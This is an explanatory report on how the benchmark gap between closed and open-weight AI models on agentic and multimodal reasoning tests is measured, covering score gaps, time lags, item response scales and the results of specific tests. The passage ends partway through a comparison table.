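# The gap between closed and open-weight AI models on agentic reasoning tests

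## Open-weight models, closed models and the question between them

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine the model's output. Some developers release open-weight models, meaning they publish the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the model. Others keep the weights on their own servers, or on those of licensed hosts, and sell access to these closed, or proprietary, models over the internet.

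The best closed models usually score higher than the best open-weight models on tests that require exploration, tool use and reasoning over many steps. People often take these scores to mean that the gap is widening. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on what the tests measure, which models were available at the time of the comparison, and how the gap is defined.

### What each kind of access permits

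Someone who has a model's weights can run it on private data without asking anyone, continue its training for a new purpose, or study its internals. The developer cannot see what that person does with the model or take it back. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, set the price, refuse requests, close accounts, and withdraw the model.

Open source requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of the term, also asks for an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included one. It also describes a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, the data and the training code. Missing training data matters when comparing test scores, because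 outsiders need it to check whether a model, open-weight or closed, was trained on the test questions.

Open-weight models also differ in their licences. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the end of 2026, under its own licence, according to the model card, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has a separate label for open weights whose terms limit commercial use, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

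Not everyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, which requires data-centre hardware. Smaller models are somewhat less capable. In Mozilla's September figures, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored twenty-three below. Many users therefore rent open-weight models from a hosting company, much as they would a closed model, though they can choose the host or host the model themselves.

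Access to closed models also varies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply through a verification programme. Companies have also trained models that they have not released at all. Public comparisons leave these out, so "the frontier" below means the highest capability of any publicly released model.

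A model can also change from closed to open-weight. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 through its API, the interface that lets other programs send requests to a model. Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the weights had not yet been released but were promised by 4 November. Artificial Analysis therefore listed the model as proprietary. It was formally closed for twelve days and later led the open-weight group.

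### Agentic tests, images and the harness

Suppose a company's website has stopped working. In a question-and-answer test, the model might read the error message and name the most likely cause in a single reply, which a grader compares with an answer key. In an agentic test, the model gets a copy of the broken server. It runs commands, reads the output and log files, works out a likely cause, edits a setting and restarts the site. The grader checks whether the site works and ignores the model's explanation. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is an agentic test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a set of realistic command-line jobs with limited resources and a strict pass-or-fail check for each.

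These tests are hard because the jobs are long. If a job takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any mistake is fatal, the model finishes with probability *p* to the power *n*. Over fifty steps, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step finishes about 60% of jobs, while one that is right 98% of the time finishes about 36%. Real agents can notice an error and go back, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it shows how a small difference in reliability can turn into a large difference in score.

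Most headline rankings combine agentic tests with other kinds. Artificial Analysis computes its Intelligence Index from ten tests and describes four of them as agentic: two of office and professional work, one of routine business software, and Terminal-Bench. Others cover physics reasoning, factual knowledge and the reading of long documents. A model can therefore lead the index without leading on agentic work.

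"Multimodal" means that a model handles more than text, most often images and sometimes video or sound. This lets an agent do more kinds of work, such as reading a chart in a scanned report, finding a button on a screen, or checking its own work by looking at it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for K3.1 Pro's predecessor, mentions game development and computer-aided design with "vision-in-the-loop", in which the model writes code, looks at the picture the code produces, and revises. A text-only model would have to work from a description of the picture.

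A model only takes in text or images and outputs text. Separate software, called the harness, runs the commands the model proposes, returns the results, keeps notes when the record grows too long, and ends the run when time is up. Two teams can get different scores from the same model because one harness offers a search tool and three attempts while the other offers only a command line and one attempt. With closed products, it can be hard to tell where the model ends and the surrounding software begins. Mozilla points out that the index scores it reports for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol belong to deployed systems with fallbacks, meaning a backup behind the main model. Downloaded weights have no fallback unless the tester builds one.

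### The leading systems in December 2026

Three American companies lead the closed group. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Google had opened its flagship to the public a month earlier with *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post by its AI chief, Kavukcuoglu (2026). Among open-weight models, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first overall and Amazon's Ergo first among American models. Kimi K3 is included because many comparisons made in the second half of 2026 used it. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, dates its release to 27 July.

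| Model | Developer | Access | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 9 November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 17 November |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google (US) | Closed | 13 October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Open weights | 23 October (API), 4 November (weights) |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | Open weights | 1 December |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Open weights | 27 July |

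Claude Opus 5.5 is another closed Anthropic model. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the top open-weight model in an October comparison of hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the comparison in its collection *Open-weight models*.

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and a reward signal reinforces what works. The company says this training covered hundreds of domains. Willison reported that on launch day Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 on its Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, all at 53. Anthropic and OpenAI both released successors within four weeks. By 3 December, Raschka found Fable 5.2 at 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 and Ergo at 323 on a related index that Artificial Analysis designed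 for comparing models across years. This put the best open-weight model about three months behind.

Both Kimi models accept images. K3.1 Pro takes text and images and answers in text, and the card for K3 also lists video. The other open-weight models named here may not all accept images, which affects how to read many comparisons. A test that uses images can only rank models that accept them, so an open-weight model that leads on text may be missing. In that case, "the best open model" on a multimodal test is only the best of a smaller group, possibly all from one developer.

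### The argument in four premises

The claim that closed models are pulling away bundles together several statements that can be true or false separately:

1. Closed systems score higher than open-weight ones on agentic reasoning tests.
2. The difference in scores reflects a difference in capability, and not the design of the test or the date of the comparison.
3. The difference is growing.
4. It will go on growing.

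Of these claims, the claim that closed systems score higher is the closest to a plain measurement, though it still needs a named test and a rule for choosing the models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, Epoch AI found that the best closed models have led the best open-weight ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Results on single tests can differ. In Moonshot's launch figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 65.7% of the tasks, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, both closed models.

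A gap in scores may not match the gap in capability, because measurement errors that don't show in the scores can widen or narrow it. The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also describes a problem that can overstate the gap. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a bug at the host can make a model look weaker than it is.

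Whether the gap is growing is even harder to establish, because the tests change. SemiAnalysis sorts benchmarks into eras and sets the best result of each era to 100. In the early chatbot era, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 averaged 39.9 over four tests and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7. By December 2024 the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had reached 94.1 on the same scale, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, so the gap had shrunk from about 36 points to less than two. But once every model scores in the nineties, a benchmark is of little further use, and evaluators move on to harder ones, where the gap may widen again. An observer who looks only at new tests in their first months is therefore likely to see divergence, even if following a single old test to the end would probably show the same two models converging.

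Past scores alone cannot support the prediction that the gap will keep growing. The prediction also needs a lasting cause. One possible cause, which Nathan Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), is that closed labs may be able to train their models continuously on feedback from their own users. Developers who give their weights away mostly never see such feedback. Lambert thinks the long-run outcome depends more on economics than on ability, with revenue determining who can afford to continue. That is a reasonable bet, but benchmarks are poorly suited to testing it because it is a claim about business.

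Someone can accept part of this and reject the rest. A lead may be real but stay the same size for years, or it may grow for a year because one side had a run of good releases, then stop growing.

### Why regulators care

The size of the gap matters to governments because it is the time defenders have to prepare between first seeing a dangerous skill in a closed model and facing it in an open-weight model that nobody can recall. While only closed models have the skill, a handful of companies can refuse requests, watch for abuse and suspend accounts. Users of an open-weight model can remove its guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) noted in reporting on work by the UK government's AI institute. The institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

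In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received the update. Because the model's weights are open, no company can switch that ability off for everyone.

A ban on open-weight models would disrupt a lot of ordinary work that already depends on them. Mozilla counts eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight. US policymakers debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. Some laws and company policies instead require extra safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. Under those rules, the months between a closed model's release and the release of an equivalent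 open-weight model are the time available to act.

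## Score gaps, time lags and what "widening" means

At least three measures of the gap are in use. The score gap is the difference between the best closed score and the best open-weight score on one date. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model reaching it. The third measure is the ratio of the closed model's time horizon to the open-weight model's. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need.

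The same results can widen on one of these measures while holding steady on another.

### Hours, ratios and months

Suppose the best closed model has a time horizon of 12 hours that doubles every six months, and open-weight models follow the same path four months later. The doubling time is realistic, since *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper that infers human working times from benchmark results, found one of about six months. Four months is two-thirds of a doubling time, so the open-weight horizon is 12 divided by 2^(2/3), or about 7.6 hours. Six months later, both horizons have doubled.

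| | At the start | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Closed horizon | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Open-weight horizon | 7.6 hours | 15.1 hours |
| Difference | 4.4 hours | 8.9 hours |
| Ratio | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Lag | 4 months | 4 months |

The gap has doubled in half a year when measured in hours, but hasn't changed when measured in months or as a ratio. The difference in hours is a poor test of whether closed models are pulling away, because it grows even when open-weight models match each advance after the same delay. It can still matter to customers. A customer with a 20-hour job could rely on neither model at the start, but six months later the closed model finishes such a job more often than not, while the open-weight model doesn't.

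For steady exponential growth, one formula links the ratio and the lag:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

As long as the doubling time stays fixed, the ratio and the lag rise and fall together. When progress speeds up, they can change differently. If horizons start doubling every four months and open-weight models stay four months behind, the ratio climbs from 1.59 to 2. If the ratio stays at 1.59 instead, the lag shrinks to about 2.7 months. During an acceleration, reports of a growing gap in ability and of a steady or shrinking lag can therefore both be correct.

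### Why one ability gap produces many score gaps

Most benchmarks report a percentage, so models of very different ability can all score near 100% on an easy test or near 0% on a hard one. To address this, evaluators use item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. It uses the results to estimate both each model's ability and each test's difficulty on a common scale.

The version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this formula, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out:

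expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly the score changes around that point.

With a slope of 1, two models one unit of ability apart score 50% and 73% on a test whose difficulty matches the weaker model's ability. They score 95% and 98% on a test three units easier, and 2% and 5% on a test four units harder. The ability gap is the same each time, but the score gap is 23 points on the first test and about 3 on each of the others. On all three tests, the stronger model's odds of success (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) are about 2.7 times the weaker model's.

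*A benchmark is a sensor*, an online essay, describes a trade-off in choosing how difficult test questions should be. If every question is equally difficult, the test separates models sharply within a narrow range of ability and hardly at all outside it. Varying the difficulty covers a wider range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

The curve also shows that the score gap can narrow or widen while the lag stays the same. In the earlier example, the closed model has a horizon of 12 hours and the open-weight model has one of 7.6 hours. If, for simplicity, the odds of finishing a task equal the horizon divided by the task's length, the closed model starts at 86% on two-hour tasks and the open-weight model at 79%. Six months later they score 92% and 88%, so the gap has narrowed from about 7 points to 4. On 48-hour tasks, they start at 20% and 14% and rise to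 33% and 24%, so the gap has widened from about 6 points to 9. An evaluator would therefore see convergence on the short tasks and divergence on the long ones, even though the open-weight model is four months behind throughout.

A change in the score gap is hard to interpret without knowing where the two models sit on the test's S-shaped curve of scores over time. On new tests, the gap tends to widen in the first months, as it would under a constant time lag while both models are still in the lower half of the curve.

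### How the ECI joins different tests into one scale

No model has been run on every benchmark, and old and new models often have none in common. The ECI connects models through overlaps in the benchmarks they were run on. If model A took an easy test and a medium one, and model B took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links both models and the other two tests. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI currently uses 41 benchmarks.

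*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model has one unknown (its ability) and each benchmark has two (difficulty and slope), which makes 255 unknowns. The method finds the values that best reproduce the scores. The current version of the index uses Bayesian statistics to do this, which gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a central estimate. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end of the curve carry little information about ability.

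The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if every ability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if they all double and the slopes halve. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An 8-point gap, the average for early 2026, is therefore 40% of the distance between those two models.

How much a one-point difference in ECI changes a test score depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI have a slope of 0.21. For an open-weight model 4 points below that difficulty and a closed model 4 points above it, the formula predicts scores of 42% and 58% on WeirdML, and 30% and 70% on ARC-AGI. The 8-point ECI gap therefore produces a score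 gap of 16 percentage points on WeirdML and 40 on ARC-AGI.

The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's abilities, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark but worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A lag on the overall index may therefore differ from the lag in image-based or agentic work. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

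*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. On this view, the spacing between ECI scores comes from the assumptions of the statistical model that produces them, so stretching the top of the scale would widen the gap between leading AI models without any change in what they can do.

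The objection weakens claims about the size of the score gap, and claims that the gap has grown from, say, 7 points to 8. It weakens claims about the time lag much less, because the lag depends only on the models' order and release dates, and stretching the scale changes neither.

### CAISI's 400-point scale

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simpler version of item response theory. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI applies the formula to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks and gives every task the same slope. It then sets the scale so that a gap of *d* points multiplies the odds of success by 10^(*d* ÷ 400), which means a 400-point gap multiplies them by ten.

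A model that scores 400 points higher than another has 10 times the odds of succeeding at a task. If the weaker model has a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, the stronger one has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. A 10% chance for the weaker model corresponds to 53% for the stronger one, and a 90% chance to almost 99%. A 200-point lead multiplies the odds by about three.

CAISI (2026) scored the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 at 1260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. The two models were 3 percentage points apart on a mathematics competition and 39 apart on a set of hacking challenges.

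CAISI's points have a fixed meaning in odds and ECI points don't, so the sizes of the two gaps can't be compared directly. The two comparisons also group models differently. CAISI draws one line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, so it measures a lag between countries. This lag resembles the one between closed and open-weight models only because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

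### How Epoch AI arrives at four months

On the ECI, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each of the 148 days, take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available by then.
2. Draw a random sample from the full set of benchmark scores, with replacement, so that some scores appear twice and others drop out. Refit the whole index to this sample, which gives every model a slightly different score. Repeat this many times. Statisticians call each repetition a bootstrap sample.
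3. Within each sample, compare the open-weight model with every earlier record holder. Both scores come from the same refit, so a change that lifts or lowers the two models together cancels out. This is what makes the samples "paired".
4. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, count it as having plausibly caught up with that record holder.
5. Find the most recent date on which the record holder was a model that the open-weight one had caught up with. The time since then is that day's lag. Average over all the days.

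The 5% rule favors open-weight models. An open-weight model can count as matching a closed model even if its central estimate is lower and it scores below the closed model in 94% of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The scores on the last day of the period, 28 May 2026, show where the extra two months come from. The best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, and the best closed model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4. The first model to score above 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, so the strict rule gives a lag of 191 days, a little over six months. But Gemini 3 Pro scored only 153.5 and the next record holder, GPT-5.2 Pro, only 154.2, and all these scores are uncertain by several points. If Kimi K2.6 counts as level with both, the lag runs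 from 5 February 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex reached 155.9, and is 112 days, a little under four months. Each record treated as a tie shortens the lag by the weeks or months for which it stood.

The same rule means that uncertainty shortens the estimated lag. An open-weight model with few test results has a wide range of plausible scores, so it will beat a stronger rival in more of the samples. CAISI warned that such ranges can be very wide when evidence is thin in its preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, whose score for hacking ability rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Four months is best understood as the lag that the data can establish with some confidence, while six months is closer to a best estimate.

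A quick calculation supports the longer figure of six months. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. At that rate, the 8-point gap equals roughly seven months. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the gap, 7 to 11 points, corresponds to six to nine months. Because the calculation uses central estimates and doesn't count near-ties as matches, its result should be closer to the strict six-month figure than to the four-month one. It also assumes the frontier rises steadily, though it actually rises in uneven steps, which could account for the remaining month.

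The time lag that a score gap represents also depends heavily on the pace of progress. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. At that rate, the same 8 points would amount to 16 months.

Ability can also be converted into time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that equal steps in ability correspond to roughly equal multiples of the time horizon. A straight line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A constant gap in ability therefore implies a roughly constant ratio between time horizons. On their figures, a gap of 8 ECI points corresponds to a ratio of about 3.5. This is far above the 1.59 in the worked example because this method gives a lag closer to seven months than four, and because their fit implies that horizons currently double about every four months. The conversion is rough because it relies on models from 2025 and earlier.

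The UK government's AI Security Institute measures the time lag by finding the closed model that performs most like the open-weight one and comparing their release dates. Clark (2026) gives an example in *Import AI 465*, where GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. This method is easy to understand, but the closest match may not be the first closed model to have reached that level. In Epoch AI's September scores, the earlier closed model nearest to Kimi K3 is Claude Opus 4.8, released seven weeks before it, but the first to score higher than Kimi K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, released more than four months before it.

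The lag also depends on the choice of release date. Epoch AI dates Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026, when customers could first use it, while SemiAnalysis uses 27 July, when anyone could download it. On 20 July, Clark reported that the UK institute was still waiting for the weights. Using the earlier date shortens the lag by 11 days.

### Looking back and looking forward

The question "How far behind are open-weight models today?" can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is the time since the closed frontier was last at the level of today's best open-weight model. The forward-looking lag is the time until an open-weight model matches today's best closed model. The two lags would be equal if open-weight models followed the closed frontier at a constant delay, but in practice they can differ greatly.

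On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that scores 139.7 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The first closed model above that level, OpenAI's o1, had come out 34 days earlier, so the backward-looking lag was about a month. But o1 scored 142.7, and no open-weight model exceeded that until Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 on 25 July, which makes the forward-looking lag 186 days. DeepSeek's May update of R1 came within a point of o1, so if near-ties counted, the forward-looking lag might have been a little over four months. Either way, the one-month backward-looking lag greatly understated how long open-weight models would take to catch up with o1.

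Epoch AI's daily procedure measures the backward-looking lag, as do the methods of CAISI and the UK institute. The forward-looking lag matters to governments because it is the time they have to prepare.

Nobody can measure the forward-looking lag for a closed model until an open-weight model matches it. Open-weight models have matched some recent closed models but not others, and an average of only the completed cases is too low because it leaves out the slow ones. Suppose closed labs reach a new level every month, and open-weight models take three months to match half of these levels and nine months to match the other half. The true average lag is six months. But among levels reached in the past six months, every completed case took three months, so the average is three. The bias is strongest for the most recent period, so open-weight models can seem to be catching up faster even when they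 are slowing down.

In the September scores, for example, Kimi K3 passed the level of GPT-5.3 Codex 161 days after that model's release. GPT-5.4 Pro came out a month after GPT-5.3 Codex, and no open-weight model had matched its score by 1 September, 180 days after its release. An average of completed cases would count the 161 days but leave out the longer, unfinished wait. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and they record each unfinished case as "at least this long".

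Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was susceptible to a version of this bias. For each ECI level, Epoch AI measured the time between the closed frontier reaching it and an open-weight model catching up, then averaged these times, leaving out levels that only closed models had reached. The daily method of 2026 avoids the problem because it compares each day's open-weight model only with the past, but it can't show how long current gaps will last.

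## Results on multimodal exploration and reasoning tests

On OmniGAIA, a test from February 2026 that combines video, sound and web searches, the best closed model scored 62.5% and the best open-weight model 13.3%. On AgentVQA, which came out in October, the best closed model led by less than eight percentage points. The two tests require different skills and compare different kinds of models, so these figures don't show that the gap narrowed between February and October.

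### What counts as exploration

Exploration means gathering information by acting. Suppose someone sends an agent a photo of a bus stop and asks when the next bus to the airport leaves. Reading the name of the stop from the sign is perception. Picking the right departure from a timetable the agent already has is reasoning. Finding the timetable is exploration, because the agent has to decide what to search for, open a page, notice that the page covers only weekdays, and search again.

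An agent can perceive and reason well but still fail a task because it never looks for information it needs, such as a timetable. A test that supplies the timetable along with a photo can't detect that failure.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based computer games, tests exploration most directly. According to the online essay *Gap between human frontier models*, it appeared in March 2026 with 135 games, none of which states its rules or goal. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, a player has to find out by playing how to move, how combat works and where the patrols go. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists four skills the games require: exploration, modelling (learning to predict what the game will do next), setting goals, and planning. People can solve all of the games.

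### Tests in which the model must search or play

*OmniGAIA* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) has 360 questions about videos with sound, or about pictures paired with audio recordings. The longest video is almost 40 minutes long. The model being tested can search the web, open pages and run code, and it gives free-form answers. A second model compares each answer with the answer key.

Each question links several facts in a chain. Google's Gemini 3 Flash first described each clip in detail, including speech, visible text and background noise. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 turned the descriptions into a network of people, places and events, then searched the web and other clips for facts to add. Finally, the researchers replaced specific names with vague descriptions, so that a model has to follow the whole chain to reach the answer. For example, a model might be given a clip of a guided tour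 of a railway bridge and asked how many years later "another bridge by the same designer" opened. It would need to find the designer's name in the clip, identify the other bridge, look up both opening dates and subtract.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 51.7%. The best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen-3-Omni, scored 13.3%. On the hardest questions, Gemini 3 Pro fell to 38.5% and Qwen-3-Omni to 9.0%.

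Differences in tool use help explain the gap. Gemini 3 Flash made an average of 4.4 tool calls per question, while Qwen-3-Omni made 0.2. Qwen-3-Omni answered most questions without looking anything up, even though the researchers had screened out questions that didn't require tools. Its score is therefore little guide to how well it would search if it searched more often. All the models had the same tools, but a different prompt or harness might have led Qwen-3-Omni to use them more often.

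*FinMTM* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tests the same models on several kinds of task based on financial charts and documents, so readers can compare tasks with and without tools. In the agent tasks, the researchers mask details such as the company's name in the image and make the question vaguer. The model has to work out which company the chart shows and call financial data tools to get the figures.

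| FinMTM task | Best closed score | Best open-weight score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 92.1 | 84.5 | 7.6 |
| Multiple choice | 79.6 | 51.0 | 28.6 |
| Agent tasks | 53.6 | 35.2 | 18.4 |

The gap is widest on the multiple-choice questions, even though they involve no tools. On those, the model has to pick out all the incorrect statements, and a single bad selection reduces its score for the question to zero. The gap on agent tasks is narrower but still more than twice as wide as on single-choice questions, which suggests that open-weight models fall behind when they have to act.

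Another possible reason the gap differs between single-choice and agent tasks is the S-shaped curve that links ability to scores. The closed model's odds of success are about 2.1 times the open-weight model's on both types of task. This conversion to odds is rough because the agent scores give some credit for good planning as well as for the final answer, but it suggests that the wider gap could come from the difficulty of the tasks.

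Google accounts for most of the lead that closed models hold on FinMTM's agent tasks. Its Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.6, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 35.9, almost the same as the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B at 35.2. The researchers could run GPT-5 on only part of the test.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly the best closed models can improve. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. GPT-5.6 Sol later raised the record to 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported. In September, six months after the test came out, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

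When Opus 5 took the lead, it was 22 points ahead of the best model from another closed lab. Scores on this test rise so fast that any two developers can be far apart for a few weeks, so an open-weight model trailing by 22 points would not be evidence that openness caused the gap.

The harness made an even larger difference. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes between turns. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that uses OpenAI's features for preserving hidden reasoning between turns and compressing long conversations. Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and its score at low reasoning effort rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. With the second harness and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

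All of these scores belong to closed models. Open-source entries have competed for a separate prize, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the first winner, a program by Tufa Labs called "The Duck". It stores the game's state as Python variables and has a small open model write and run code to decide each move. Because The Duck uses a small model inside a purpose-built program, its performance is weak evidence of how Kimi K3.1 Pro would do in the standard harness. An open-weight model's standard score also can't be fairly compared with Astra's 99.9%; a tester would first need to build the model a comparable harness.

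### Tests that supply the evidence

*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) asks models about situations that agents face, but the models never act in them. It turns 1,000 examples from 23 existing datasets into multiple-choice questions, with a fifth from each of five areas: websites and apps, first-person video, robotics, games, and spatial planning.

One candidate question shows a phone screen and asks for the next step in deleting an account with Lyft, the ride-hailing company. Three of the options are places to tap, given as coordinates, and the fourth is to open the list of apps. The intended answer is to tap the Lyft icon. But opening the list of apps would also work, with one extra step, and the question doesn't require the shortest route. The researchers repaired or removed questions with flaws like this, and only about 22% of the original candidates remained.

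Multiple-choice questions need exactly one right answer, so they leave out tasks that allow several routes. On a real phone, an agent that chose a longer route to deleting an account would still delete it. The format also gives a model no chance to recover from a mistake. It mainly tests whether the model understands the scene and can choose a sensible next step.

| Model | Access | Websites and apps | First-person video | Games | Spatial planning | Robotics | Average |
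|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Closed | 40.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | Closed | 47.0 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 51.0 | 45.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Open weights | 30.0 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 42.5 | 50.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | 22.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 53.0 | 39.0 | 48.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 35.5 | 60.0 | 50.5 | 41.0 | 33.0 | 44.0 |

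The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 7.6 points. With 1,000 questions, each average has a margin of error of about three points, so the lead is probably real, but the order of the two open-weight models is uncertain. Both open-weight models scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8.

Much of the lead over the open-weight models comes from websites and apps. Without that area, Qwen3.8 27B and GPT-5.6 Sol are nearly tied, averaging 56.1% and 57.0%, though Gemini 3.7 Flash stays ahead at 63.0%. Kimi K3 scored 22% on websites and apps, about what guessing among four options would give. Many of these questions involve finding a precise point on the screen, and the researchers wrote the coordinates in each model's usual format. Kimi K3's low score could mean that it is bad at locating buttons, or that the coordinate format didn't suit it.

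Scores on a test that doesn't require models to act can still predict which models act well. Gupta and colleagues compared their results with those from SpatialWorld, in which models move around simulated environments. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on AgentVQA's spatial planning questions as on SpatialWorld's physical tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.895 (1 would be a perfect match). The other four areas matched less well. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between models. The order could be the same on both tests even if the closed models led by 8 points on one and 40 on the other.

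Epoch AI tests a similar mix of perception and spatial reasoning with 60 photos from three IKEA furniture builds. The model gets its evidence from the photos, so it doesn't have to explore. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. In September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones.

A seven-month lag can mean a large score gap on a test where scores rise this quickly. If the best score rose evenly, it gained about 5 points a month, so a model seven months behind would score around 44% when the leader scored 80%. The actual rise was probably less even, and three pieces of furniture are a narrow sample. Still, seven months is well above the four-month average lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a little above the six months under the index's stricter rule.

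### Whether the models are comparable

Comparing a small open-weight model with a company's flagship can't measure the frontier gap, because it leaves out the strongest open-weight models. Differences in release date, input types and tools can also distort the result.

| Test | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Largest open-weight model tested | Does the model act? |
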